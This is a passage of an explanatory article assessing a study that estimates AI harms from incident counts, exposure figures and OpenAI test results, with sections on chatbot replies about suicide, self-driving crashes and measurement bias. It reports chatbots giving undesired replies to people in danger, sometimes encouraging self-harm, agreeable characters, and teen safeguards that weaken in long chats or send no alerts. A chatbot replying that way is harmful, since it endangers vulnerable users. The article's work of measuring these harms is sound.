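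Finally, the researchers used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot's replies were "undesired", meaning they fell short of the company's guidelines. Their estimates were 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
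| Conversations with undesired replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with undesired replies | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The rate therefore fell by almost half while the total rose, and the researchers label the trend "mitigating". (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the conclusion is right.)

Under the three-factor formula, three times the exposure and 0.56 times the rate would have multiplied the number of AIID entries by 1.7. The number rose sixfold, so entries per undesired conversation must have risen about 3.6-fold. Part of that increase comes from the composite narratives and safety tests among the 2025 entries. Counting only the six entries about individuals, the increase is 1.8-fold. The sixfold rise in the raw count therefore doesn't show that chatbots became six times as harmful.

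Annual totals also don't show the rise and fall within 2025. By the same calculation, undesired conversations peaked at roughly 600,000 a month in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, slightly below the figure for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

### Testing the assumptions

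The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share, averaged over the months of the year. The number of users and the 0.15 percent figure affect the totals but barely change the rate.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company deliberately built the tests around hard cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The true rates are probably much lower. If they were a tenth of the estimates, or 6 percent in 2024 and 3.3 percent in 2025, there would have been 240,000 and 400,000 undesired conversations instead of millions, but the rate would still have fallen by the same proportion.

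That reasoning holds only if the tests exaggerate every model's failures equally, which they may not. A test made from one model's mistakes will make that model look especially bad, so its successor will probably score better even if it is no safer overall.

Some of OpenAI's other results support a real improvement. The company estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies about self-harm by 65 percent in actual use, close to the 60 percent drop that the researchers assumed between September and October. They also assumed that the share fell by 87 percent overall, from 60 percent with the older GPT-4o to 8 percent with the October model. But clinicians who compared the two models' replies to difficult conversations found a drop of only 52 percent, and they agreed with one another about 71 to 77 percent of the time. If the share had fallen by 52 percent in August and stayed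 there, the rate for 2025 would have been about 43 percent instead of 33. It would still have fallen, but by less than a third.

The estimated rise in total harm depends on the assumption that the share of undesired conversations stayed at 0.15 percent. OpenAI published this estimate in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every week since January 2024. If the true share in 2024 had been above 0.25 percent, that year would have had more than 4 million undesired conversations, and the total would have fallen in 2025.

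People's use of chatbots changes over time. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice had become the largest category of requests by October 2026. In surveys cited by Mengesha and colleagues, the share of American adults who used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 32 percent. Both findings make it less plausible that conversations about suicide are a constant share of chatbot use, though neither measures those conversations.

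The share is also hard to measure because such conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users show suicidal intent, and the detection software finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 600 others. The company would report 0.15 percent. If an update halved the false alarms, the figure would drop to 0.12 percent even if users behaved exactly as before. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

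Applying one company's figures to all chatbots adds another uncertainty, which grew as ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell to about 60 percent. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users, so its rate of undesired replies could be quite different.

An average can also hide a vulnerable group within one product. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2 percent of them talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. That could still mean almost 20,000 of every million teenage users, and such long conversations can weaken OpenAI's safeguards. An independent test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT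 for Teens Risk Assessment*, found that some of the product's protections for teenagers worked. But parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts.

The estimate's most important limitation is how it defines harm. It counts all undesired replies equally, whether they leave out a helpline number or encourage someone to die. Most people who receive an undesired reply do not go on to hurt themselves, and some who receive a good reply do. The estimate therefore measures how often chatbots respond badly to people in danger, but not how many people are injured as a result.

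### How sure the researchers are

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the result as medium. They judged that the true harm figures could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice their estimates, and that the exposure figures could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For 2025, that means 2 to 8 million undesired conversations out of 8 to 18 million. They then drew random values from these ranges many times by computer and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6 percent for "mitigating", 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating".

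The published weights and formula imply that the rate fell in about 82 percent of the draws and rose in about 14 percent. The method subtracts 14 from 82, divides the resulting 68 percent between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their draws, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 31.6 percent is therefore not the probability that the rate stayed the same. This is a sensible way to penalise conflicting results, but the ranges are rough judgements. They cover errors in the size of each estimate but not the possibility that a test of hard cases is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

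### When comparing two years cancels a bias

A database that misses most harms can still show a trend correctly if it misses the same proportion every year. If it records 2 percent of 1,000 harms one year and 2 percent of 1,500 the next, its entries rise from 20 to 30, matching the true increase of 50 percent. If extra press attention raises the recorded share to 4 percent in the second year, the entries triple to 60, even though harms still rose by only 50 percent.

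The OECD found that press attention is seldom constant. Comparisons between years are therefore least reliable for subjects the press has just taken up or dropped. Late reporting causes a similar problem. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so the most recent months will usually look safer than they were.

Researchers can try to correct incident counts for public attention. In a study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues adjusted the AIID's counts for how often people searched Google for the word, and used the popularity of eight deepfake programs as a measure of exposure. After these adjustments, the rise began in March 2022, before the raw counts surged in 2023. But a wave of real scams also makes people search for deepfakes, so adjusting for searches may remove some of the real harm from the counts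 along with the effect of publicity.

When the rules for compulsory reporting change, the bias in the reports can change too. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The looser reporting rules of June 2025 may explain part of the fall, but to explain all of it they would have had to remove about 740 reports from the 2025 count, which seems too many.

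Companies also change their tests. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test questions change. Its October 2025 model gave acceptable replies in 93.3 percent of tests on self-harm intent, while the later GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84.6 percent on self-harm in a table from August 2026. The lower score may not mean that the later model was less safe.

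### Harms with no usable exposure figure

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the rate of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition but decided not to give a figure. The AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the number of arrests they covered rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. No public source shows how many searches state and local police run, and the latest figure for how many cities use the technology dates from 2020.

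For most harms from normal operation, the gap is at least as large. Outsiders often do not know which organisations use a system, let alone how many people it affects.

| System | Exposure to measure | What outsiders have | Evidence to use instead of incident counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | Weeks worked on a program's schedule | No public total | Payroll records and surveys of workers |
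| Credit scoring | Applications scored | No public total | Audits comparing borrowers with similar histories |
| Health-risk scores | Patients scored | An industry estimate of 200 million Americans a year | Audits against clinical records |
| Rent-setting software | Homes in the affected market | Partial data on which buildings use it | Rents in comparable areas |
| Engagement ranking | Hours spent on ranked feeds | Totals of users, but few figures on hours by age | Experiments with randomly assigned feeds |
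| Chatbot sycophancy | Conversations in which people seek advice | Occasional company figures | Random samples of conversations, and experiments |

People can be exposed to a system's harms without using it. Pricing software appeared to raise rents even in buildings that did not use it, and ShotSpotter's alerts delayed help for other 911 callers. An analyst who counted only the homes the software priced, or the alerts ShotSpotter sent, would leave out many of the people harmed.

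Incident reports are also the wrong tool for some harms, even when exposure is known. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are common enough to show up in the whole population, or too diffuse or private for anyone to report.

Platform data can measure both harm and exposure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies might break the company's policy on harassment, before other safeguards take effect. To produce the estimate, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. A similar estimate for self-harm or sycophancy, repeated each year with the same definitions, would be far more useful than a count of news stories. But OpenAI says its estimates sometimes have significant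 biases, and outsiders cannot check them without access to the conversations.

Unlike surveys or platform data, an experiment can show what would have happened without the system, and its result is already a rate of harm per person exposed. But small effects require very large experiments. If a feed raised the share of users who become seriously depressed in a year from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, researchers would need about 315,000 people with the feed and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X in the United States had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of participants, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. A platform has enough users to run a large enough trial.
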